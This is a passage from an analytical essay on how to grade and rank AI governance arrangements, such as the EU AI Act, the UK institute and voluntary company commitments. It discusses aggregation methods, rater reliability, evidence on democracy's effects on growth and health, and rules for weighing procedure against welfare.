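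That is a large assumption, because nobody has shown that *strong* on subsidiarity is worth as much as *strong* on corrigibility. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews the ways of combining grades that remain possible without it. If all dimensions share one ordinal scale, we cannot average the grades, but we can use their median or minimum. If each dimension has its own ordinal scale, the only continuous rules are those that depend on a single dimension or give every option the same score. This resembles Arrow's theorem, with the single dimension in the role of the dictator.

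The problem remains even when some dimensions are measured rather than graded. An evaluator might know the average number of days a regime takes to correct a mistake but have only a grade for the independence of its courts. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that covers such cases. If we can't compare dimensions on different types of scale, any complete ranking that meets a few plausible conditions must ignore all dimensions except those on one type of scale. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits comparison, since we seem able to judge that one country is more democratic than another overall. But they doubt that any single method suits every case.

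### Minimum standards

An evaluator can also set a minimum for each dimension. In Rost's companion paper on the superintelligent ruler, every dimension is a necessary condition, so a proposal that fails one is inadequate. By that rule, the UK institute and the voluntary commitments are inadequate and the other four arrangements pass. If the evaluator requires a rating of at least *adequate* on every dimension, none passes, because even medical-device regulation is *strained* on resilience.

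| Method | Result with Rost's grades | Judgment it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A complete ranking, whose top place depends on the weights | What each grade and dimension is worth |
| Minimum on every dimension | Four pass if the minimum is *strained*, none if it is *adequate* | Where to set the minimum |
| Dominance | Six pairs settled, one tied, eight undecided | Which dimensions to include |

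Using the minimum score makes most sense when a failure on one dimension undermines the others. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) uses the lowest of four scores because clear responsibilities are of little use if nobody has the authority to act. The drawback is that a minimum ignores the other scores. The UK institute and the voluntary commitments both fail on this measure, although the institute does better on all but one dimension.

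A sum has the opposite fault, because a good grade can hide a bad one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic an overall C+, which includes an A- for information sharing and a D for existential safety. The institute also publishes the separate grades. No other company beat Anthropic in any of the six areas, so its first place doesn't depend on how the areas are weighted. OpenAI's second place does depend on the weights, because Google DeepMind did better on current harms.

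It often helps to ask how extreme the weights would have to be to reverse a result. Medical-device regulation doesn't dominate the AI Act, because the Act does better on resilience. But with the 3-to-0 scores, resilience would have to count more than five times as much as each other dimension for the Act to score higher overall. People with quite different priorities could therefore agree on how to rank the two.

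### Changes since April

The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but strengthened its powers over general-purpose models. On August 2, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of these models, evaluate the models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A single corrigibility grade for the whole Act hides the difference between these two changes.

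Under Rost's indicators, an arrangement can be graded *strong* or *adequate* on corrigibility only if an outside authority has used its powers. The Act's grade of *adequate* looks generous by this test, because Rost describes powers that depended on national enforcement capacity, which most member states did not yet have. The Commission's new powers would support a higher grade only once it had used them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that campaigners urged the Commission to use them early, arguing that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

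The accountability grade could also rise. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before its powers began. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement by March. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

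If the Act's accountability grade rose to *adequate* and nothing else changed, it would dominate both the sentencing rules and the UK institute.

Rost's statement that no institution could compel a leading AI company to delay or withdraw a model became outdated in the United States with the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The companies' corrigibility grade might stay at *strained*, though, because Rost's definition of that grade covers limited or contested outside authority.

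### The AI Pluralism Index

Rost gave all the AI companies' commitments a single row, while the AI Pluralism Index, which Mushkani (2025) introduced in *Measuring What Matters*, scores each AI producer separately. The index has four equally weighted parts, each with several indicators: participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. For outside testing or audits, for example, a company gets 0 if it has none, 0.5 for occasional or poorly documented exercises, and 1 for regular ones with participants from several regions, full reports and evidence that something changed as a result.

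Coders give credit only for public evidence, such as dated documents. This makes scores easier to check, but it can miss good practices that aren't public. Companies don't lose points for disclosing incidents, and they can gain them by publishing a thorough analysis of what went wrong.

The Index calculates three scores because evidence is often missing. One counts unknown indicators as zero, one leaves them out, and one counts them as full marks. It also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the known indicators, with coverage of about 40%, and Anthropic scored 0.20, with coverage of about 28%. If coverage were the same in all four parts, counting unknowns as zero would lower the scores to about 0.13 and 0.06. Counting them as full marks would raise the scores to about 0.73 and 0.78, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Mushkani recommends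 that buyers use the lowest of the three scores and set minimums for the total, each part and coverage.

The distinction between zero and unknown is not entirely clear, because the general scoring guide also gives zero when there is no verifiable document. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them more carefully. Evaluators may call a provision absent only if a search they defined in advance supports that finding. If the search is inconclusive, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out. Evaluators must also declare any special weights before scoring and report the result with equal weights, which stops them from adjusting the weights to favor a particular country.

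Mushkani describes several tests of the Index's reliability. Two people code a sample of the same evidence separately, and analysts check whether the ranking of companies changes when they drop one of the four parts. They also compare the results with other indices. The paper gives no figure for how often the coders agreed, so small differences in the pilot scores mean little. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a qualitative guide for audits but says it is not a validated scoring method. That paper also argues that people need to be able to challenge the categories a system uses, not just its outputs. This could also apply to governance scores, since residents who object to a city's accountability grade may be objecting to what the graders counted as accountability.

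### One rater

Rost developed the dimensions and made all 36 ratings alone. Rost says the AI Act's grades for subsidiarity and resilience and the companies' grade for subsidiarity could reasonably be changed or dropped. Rost also concedes that another analyst could lower the FDA's accountability to *adequate* and the companies' corrigibility to *failing*. Lowering the FDA's grade would tie medical-device regulation with the nuclear model at 12 points. Lowering the companies' corrigibility grade would mean that the UK institute dominates them.

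All six pairwise rankings based on dominance would hold even if an evaluator made all these changes at once, so they are much safer conclusions than the order of the totals. But the changes reflect only the doubts that Rost recognized. Of the 36 grades, 27 are *adequate* or *strained*, and Rost thinks other analysts would be most likely to disagree about the boundary between those two.

More raters, working independently, would show how reliable the grades are. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of controlling AI systems in use, shows how to do this. Its author sealed the ratings before seeing those of a second rater. The second rater received the scale and descriptions, but not the author's ratings or the paper.

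Two raters who each assigned Rost's mix of grades at random would still agree on about 31% of the ratings. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters close. If they agreed on 27 of the 36 ratings, or 75%, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.64. A weighted version counts a disagreement between *adequate* and *strained* as less serious than one between *strong* and *failing*. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend calculating it before the raters discuss their differences.

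Disagreements between raters would also help show which grades are unreliable. In *Governance by Design* (2026), two raters who could not see each other's scores disagreed most about governance structures that were only partly in place. The AI Act is only partly in place, so we should expect its grades to be among the least reliable.

Raters can also let a general impression affect every grade, which psychologists call the halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) treats very similar scores on unrelated dimensions as a warning sign. The voluntary commitments' four *failing* grades could reflect four real weaknesses or one strong impression. Having each rater score a single dimension across all six arrangements would help to show which. It wouldn't help with choosing weights, because people who agree on every grade can still disagree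 about which dimensions matter most.

### Capable systems and weak institutions

Rost suspects that governance gets harder as AI systems exceed their overseers' understanding. Excluding the nuclear model, these are the numbers of *strained* or *failing* grades, ordered from least to most capable AI relative to the overseers: 3 for sentencing tools, 1 for medical devices, 3 for the AI Act, 4 for the UK institute and 6 for voluntary commitments. But the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions. The FDA dates from 1906 and has legal powers, while the companies' commitments date from 2023 and are voluntary. Rost accepts that either AI capability or institutional weakness could explain the pattern, and presents the capability explanation only as a hypothesis.

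Evaluators could separate the two explanations by comparing different arrangements for the same models. The EU's new powers and the companies' own policies now both apply to some of the most capable models. If the EU's arrangement scored better for those models, their capability could not explain the difference. Evaluators could also test the hypothesis by studying very capable systems that don't adapt to oversight, such as programs that predict protein structures.

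Another problem is that Rost graded the design of institutions more than their performance. Prabhakar and colleagues also score only what a government's documents provide, and warn that this can overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces and underrate an agency that works well without detailed rules. The North Carolina study had the same limitation. To check whether the grades predict performance, auditors could plant known faults under several arrangements and measure how many each one finds and how long it takes to fix them. If arrangements graded *strong* on corrigibility fixed faults no faster than those graded *strained*, the grade would be measuring powers that make little difference in practice.

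## Cases where procedure and welfare point different ways

An arrangement with excellent audits and appeals could still make people worse off. Most AI regimes are too new to show how often that happens. Democracy has a much longer record, and researchers have spent decades studying whether countries that adopt it become richer and healthier. Elections differ from audits and appeals, but they also let people expose and remove a bad decision-maker, so this record is indirect evidence about whether detection, contestability and correction improve people's lives.

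### Democracy and growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a country that becomes democratic and stays so has about 20% higher GDP per person after 25 years than it would have had otherwise. The data cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Democracies are richer than other countries on average, but that doesn't show that democracy made them rich. A simple before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because countries tend to become democratic after a slump, and an ordinary recovery could be mistaken for a benefit of democracy. The economists therefore compared countries whose GDP had followed similar paths in the preceding years.

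This works only if the countries that changed were not already going to grow faster for some other reason. To check this, Acemoglu and colleagues used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, which can push a country toward it regardless of its own economic prospects. They estimated an effect of about 25% with this method.

Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but let the effect differ from country to country, and the average effect fell to about 10%. Dropping only 3% to 7% of the observations also made the result from regional waves statistically insignificant.

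There may be too few countries to measure democracy's economic effect well. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, calculated that the standard method can reliably detect an effect only if democracy makes countries at least 16% richer. An estimate would have to exceed roughly 11% to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 5%, any significant positive estimate would be more than double the true effect. Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combined 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and found signs that significant results were more likely to be published. The average association was still positive, but it accounted for about 0.1% or less of the variation in growth that other factors left unexplained.

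Powerful democracies often impose sanctions on non-democracies, which could make autocracy look worse for growth than it is. The Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?* reports that democracy's effect on growth generally becomes insignificant or negative after accounting for sanctions.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) estimates that an increase in democracy equal to the difference between Mexico and Denmark lowered annual growth by 2.2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. Satellite measurements of light at night, which governments can't easily falsify, gave a similar result. To separate cause from correlation, Narita used historical conditions that influenced which countries became democratic, such as death rates among European settlers. Those conditions may also have affected growth in other ways, though the result held up under methods that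 allow for this. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because it implies that the political difference between China and the United States accounted for 6.6 percentage points of annual growth. That would leave little of the growth gap between them to be explained by China's much lower starting income.

Together, the studies give some reason to expect a modest average benefit from democracy, but little basis for predicting its effect in a particular country. Growth also varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Tudor (2025) reports in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do* that autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. Someone who fears a very bad result more than she hopes for a very good one could prefer democracy even if average growth were the same.

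*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) estimates that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have about 20% lower GDP per person than full democracies or full autocracies. One explanation is that several groups compete to extract money while nobody is answerable for the total damage. If something similar happens in AI governance, adding a weak auditor and a slow appeals body to self-governance (S) could add the expense of procedure without correcting much. Nobody has tested this, and countries differ from regulators in many ways.

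### Deaths and famines

The evidence on health is somewhat more encouraging. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compares each of 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 with a weighted mix of autocracies that resembled it in income, education, child mortality and the share of people living in cities. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was on average 3% higher in the new democracies than in the comparison group.

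Democracy's effect on child mortality is more disputed, and at least four studies have found no clear link. In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kudamatsu (2012) compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratization in 28 African countries, which avoided many of the problems of comparing countries. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12%. With a couple of exceptions, Kudamatsu found no such fall where a dictator held multiparty elections and won them.

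This suggests that elections help when the government can lose. Similarly, when Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure of democracy, its association with deaths from injuries and noncommunicable diseases disappeared. An appeals body that never rules against the agency may be as ineffective as elections the government cannot lose.

The welfare effects of democratization also seem to depend on how it happens. Reeves and Sochas (2022), in *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?*, examined 51 transitions and found that child mortality afterward was lower than expected where protest had led the change and higher than expected where violence had. They argue that protest movements have to build broad coalitions, which then govern more responsively. If so, some of the improvement that other studies attribute to elections may be due to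 these coalitions.

Sen's claim that democracies with a free press avoid substantial famines is bolder than these claims about averages, because a single clear exception would refute it. People can still argue about what counts as substantial. Sen attributes the absence of famines to pressure from voters and journalists, which is weaker when a harm is constant and attracts little attention. Tudor reports that democracies have no advantage in preventing child malnutrition. An AI regime with good procedures might likewise prevent conspicuous disasters but not a slow loss of skills or friendships.

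### When a majority is likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to expect good decisions from a vote. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct answer, that everyone votes for the answer they believe is correct, and that the votes are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

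In the earlier example of 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 5,100. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count typically varies, is √(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50. The majority is wrong only if the count falls about two standard deviations below 5,100, so it is right about 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97%, but reaching that figure would take about 29,000 voters.

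Independence matters far more than the number of voters. Suppose the 10,000 voters each copy one of nine equally popular commentators, who judge independently and are each right 51% of the time. The electorate is then no more reliable than a panel of those nine, whose majority is right about 52% of the time. Similarly, if three expert reviewers at a licensing agency are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three rely on the same test results from the developer, the figure could stay at 80%.

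Critics also object that knowledge is unevenly spread. If a hiring system wrongly rejects people from one small group, members of that group may know about the fault while everyone else thinks it works. Most voters could then be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding more voters like them would make the result worse.

If the theorem's assumptions did hold, members of the losing minority would have to conclude that they were almost certainly mistaken. They would then have little reason to keep objecting, even though continued dissent is one way a majority finds out that it was wrong.

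### Good by which standard

The jury theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. Studies of democracy make a similar assumption when they count growth or longer lives as success. Showing that a procedure tends to produce good results requires a standard for good results, and people who disagree deeply don't share one.

In Narita's results, democracy in this century appears to have lowered growth, but also to have reduced income inequality and slowed the rise in carbon dioxide emissions. People who accept all of these results could still cite them against democracy if they care most about prosperity, or in its favor if they care most about equality or the climate.

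One reply is to judge procedures only by outcomes that are bad on nearly every view, such as Estlund's "primary bads". A safety campaigner, a civil libertarian and a start-up founder would all count in democracy's favor Kudamatsu's finding that infant mortality fell after democratization in sub-Saharan Africa. But they could agree that early death is bad and still disagree about how much income or freedom to give up to prevent it.

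The reply is also weakest in the cases where an AI regulator would most need it. The AI outcomes that nearly everyone would call bad are mass-casualty disasters, and there is no long record of which procedures prevent them. Effects on jobs, prices and privacy are common enough to measure, but people disagree about how to value them.

However, evaluators don't need a common standard if a procedure does well by each of their own. The founder can check the evidence on growth, and the campaigner the evidence on deaths. *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development* (Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published since 2010 and concluded that democracy improves growth, health, gender equality and peace. The evidence on inequality, poverty, corruption and education was mixed or showed no effect. People with different priorities could therefore all find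 some support for democracy, but someone who cares mainly about poverty would not find much.

### Open decisions that cost lives

An open process can adopt a policy that kills people. Narita estimates that increasing a country's level of democracy by the difference between Mexico's and Denmark's led to 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022, or 11,200 in a country of 50 million. Democracies seem to have done worse because their early Covid restrictions were weaker and narrower, not because they acted more slowly. If less democratic governments hid deaths, democracies would look worse by comparison, and satellite images can't correct for that.

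Even if the estimate is right, some citizens would say they knowingly accepted more risk in exchange for more freedom. A welfare-based criterion could count that freedom as a benefit, but it would also have to count the deaths of people who hadn't agreed to the exchange.

People's lives can also improve greatly under bad procedures, even when they can't remove their government. Between 1996 and 2016, life expectancy rose by ten years or more in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda. Bollyky and colleagues describe these countries' multiparty elections as ones that only the opposition could lose. Foreign aid contributed heavily to the gains, so these cases don't show that autocracy caused them.

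Safeguards can lead to deaths by causing delay. Suppose an AI system that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would save 200 lives a month if it works and cause 300 deaths a month if it has a hidden fault. An outside check would take four months and would find any fault. If hospitals wait for the result and the system works, 800 people die who could have been saved. If they start at once and the system is faulty, it causes 1,200 deaths before they switch it off. Starting at once saves more lives on average if the chance of a fault is below 40%.

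In this example, welfare conflicts only with the order of the steps, because hospitals still need the check to know when to stop using the system. A procedural standard can avoid much of the harm caused by delay if it requires that an outside body be able to inspect and halt a system, but requires inspection before use only where early harm could be large and permanent.

### Beings who cannot complain

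People tend to do better when their government has to listen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. For the same reason, we have reason to expect governments to neglect anyone who can never vote, sue or complain.

Infants can't do these things either, but their parents can. Tudor reports that, across Africa, democracy reduced infant mortality only in rural areas, possibly because a large majority of African voters are rural. A representative seems to help most when she cares about those she represents and politicians need her support.

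People born a century from now have nobody to contest today's decisions for them. Suppose an arrangement gives 1 unit of welfare to each of 100 living people and takes 3 units from each of 100 future people. Nobody complains, so its record on contestability looks perfect, but total welfare falls by 200. Emissions have grown more slowly in democracies than in other countries, which suggests that democracies don't always neglect the future, although slower economic growth may explain part of the difference.

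Animals can't file complaints, but people can sometimes detect harm to them. If a farm uses AI to keep more chickens in each barn, inspectors can count injuries and deaths. For a court to protect the chickens, someone must have the right to bring a case on their behalf, and the court must have a reason to treat their injuries as more than damage to the farmer's property.

With AI systems, it is uncertain whether anyone could even detect a welfare problem. A developer can train a model to complain or to deny that anything is wrong, so neither its complaints nor their absence would be good evidence of its welfare, if it has any. The company best placed to investigate would also bear much of the cost of finding a problem.

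A welfare-based criterion has an advantage over procedural criteria in that it can count beings who cannot speak for themselves, even if no one complains. But it counts them only if the evaluator chooses to include them. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence, for example, left out future generations and digital minds. A public trustee could challenge such omissions, but this procedure would itself depend on some estimate of what was good for the beings concerned.

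### Four ways to combine the criteria

When procedure and welfare conflict, an evaluator needs a rule for combining them. Suppose two evaluators each score licensing, disclosure and self-governance out of 100 for welfare, and agree on one procedural score for each arrangement.

| | Welfare, evaluator 1 | Welfare, evaluator 2 | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 70 |
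| S | 80 | 10 | 20 |

Evaluators could put welfare first and use procedure only to break ties, or do the reverse. They could also use a weighted sum of the two scores. Or they could reject any arrangement below a minimum procedural score and choose the one with the highest welfare from the rest.

| Rule | Evaluator 1 chooses | Evaluator 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare first | S | L |
| Procedure first | D | D |
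| Weighted sum, procedure counts for 20% | S | L |
| Weighted sum, procedure counts for 50% | D | D |
| Floor of 50, then welfare | L | L |

Putting welfare first leaves almost no role for procedure, because exact ties are rare. The evaluators could treat small differences as ties, since their scores are only estimates. If evaluator 2 ignored gaps of 5 points or less, she would choose D instead of L. Putting procedure first leaves welfare with almost no role, ranking D above L even if L saved a million lives and D scored only one point higher on procedure.

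A weighted sum avoids both extremes, but the choice of weight can determine the answer. Evaluator 1 chooses S if procedure gets less than about 36% of the weight, L if it gets between 36% and 40%, and D if it gets more. She would have to defend choosing one weight over another a few percentage points away, which no evidence could justify.

With the floor, both evaluators choose L. If evaluator 1's scores are right, the floor makes the outcome 20 points worse, because L is worth 60 and S is worth 80. If evaluator 2's are right, the floor prevents a 45-point loss from S. Someone who doesn't know which evaluator is right, and who thinks the two sets of scores use the same scale, should prefer L unless she is more than about 69% sure that evaluator 1 is right.

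But evaluator 2 would choose L anyway, so only evaluator 1 gives anything up. She has good reason to accept the floor if it will apply to many future decisions and will sometimes exclude an option that she fears and evaluator 2 likes. If it applies only to this decision, she might reasonably object that it just lets evaluator 2 win.

The floor also produces agreement here only because both evaluators rank L above D. If evaluator 2 gave D a score of 60, the evaluators would disagree about whether to adopt L or D. That dispute would matter much less, though, because neither would lose more than 10 points from getting the other's choice, whereas evaluator 2 would lose 50 if S replaced D.

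### Who sets the floor

A floor of 60 would leave only D, while a floor of 20 would allow all three arrangements. Whoever sets the floor can therefore decide the result. In the earlier voting cycle over L, D and S, a floor that excluded one option would also determine which of the other two won.

Two safeguards are to set the floor before anyone scores the arrangements and to require broad agreement on it. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory of constitutions, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best decision rule minimizes the sum of two burdens, the risk that others will impose a harmful decision on you and the time everyone spends bargaining. Requiring more people to agree reduces the first but increases the second. The same reasoning applies to how high the floor should be, since stronger rights of challenge protect people but also slow decisions down.

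Buchanan and Tullock assume that people are too uncertain about their long-term prospects to know which rule will favor them. But a company with a model ready for release knows very well how much a demanding floor would burden it. It may be less sure how the floor would affect it in 2035, when it could be objecting to a rival's release of a dangerous model. A floor that takes effect after several years might therefore be easier to agree on, but it would not cover models released before then.

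Some would object that any floor imposes contested values. Thomas Christiano similarly argues that expecting people to propose only laws that others can reasonably accept imposes on those who comply, because they have to live in a society that falls short of their own standards. Evaluator 1 could say the same about living under L. A lower floor that required only incident reports and outside audits would impose less on her, but people who saw a mistake would be unable to do anything about it.

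A minimum procedural score needs exceptions. Without them, a minimum of 50 would reject an arrangement that scores 49 on procedure and 90 on welfare, and accept one that scores 51 and 15. A legislature could allow a temporary exemption in an emergency, with a fixed end date and a published reason. If officials could renew the exemption without a new vote, the arrangement might never have to meet the minimum.

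### Opening welfare estimates to challenge

Officials could also apply procedural standards to the welfare estimates. An agency would publish the outcomes it considered, the probabilities it assigned to them, whose welfare it counted and how it combined the results. People could challenge any of these before an independent panel, and trustees could challenge the omission of future people or animals. The agency would have to answer each challenge or change its estimate, and would later compare its forecasts with what happened.

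The two evaluators nearly agree about L and D, so most of their dispute is about S. Suppose both think S is worth 90 without a disaster and −110 with one. Evaluator 1 puts the chance of disaster at 5%, which gives S an expected value of 80, and evaluator 2 puts it at 40%, which gives 10. Evaluator 1 would switch to L if she thought the chance was above 15%, and evaluator 2 would switch to S if she thought it was below 17.5%. Publishing the estimates would show them that they need to settle only whether the chance is above or below roughly 16%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

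Research on democracy and growth provides an example of such a challenge. Acemoglu and colleagues made their data public, and Eberhardt used it to show that the average effect of democracy on growth might be half as large as they had estimated and that some of the results depended on a small share of the observations. The dispute became narrower and more precise, but it was not settled.

If the evaluators agreed on the chance of disaster but disagreed about how bad it would be, a panel could make that clear but could not determine who was right. Challenging estimates also takes money and expertise, which gives an AI company that can hire economists to dispute every unfavorable number an advantage over a tenants' union that may struggle to dispute one. Public funding for challengers would help, as would a deadline after which the agency must decide using its best estimate.
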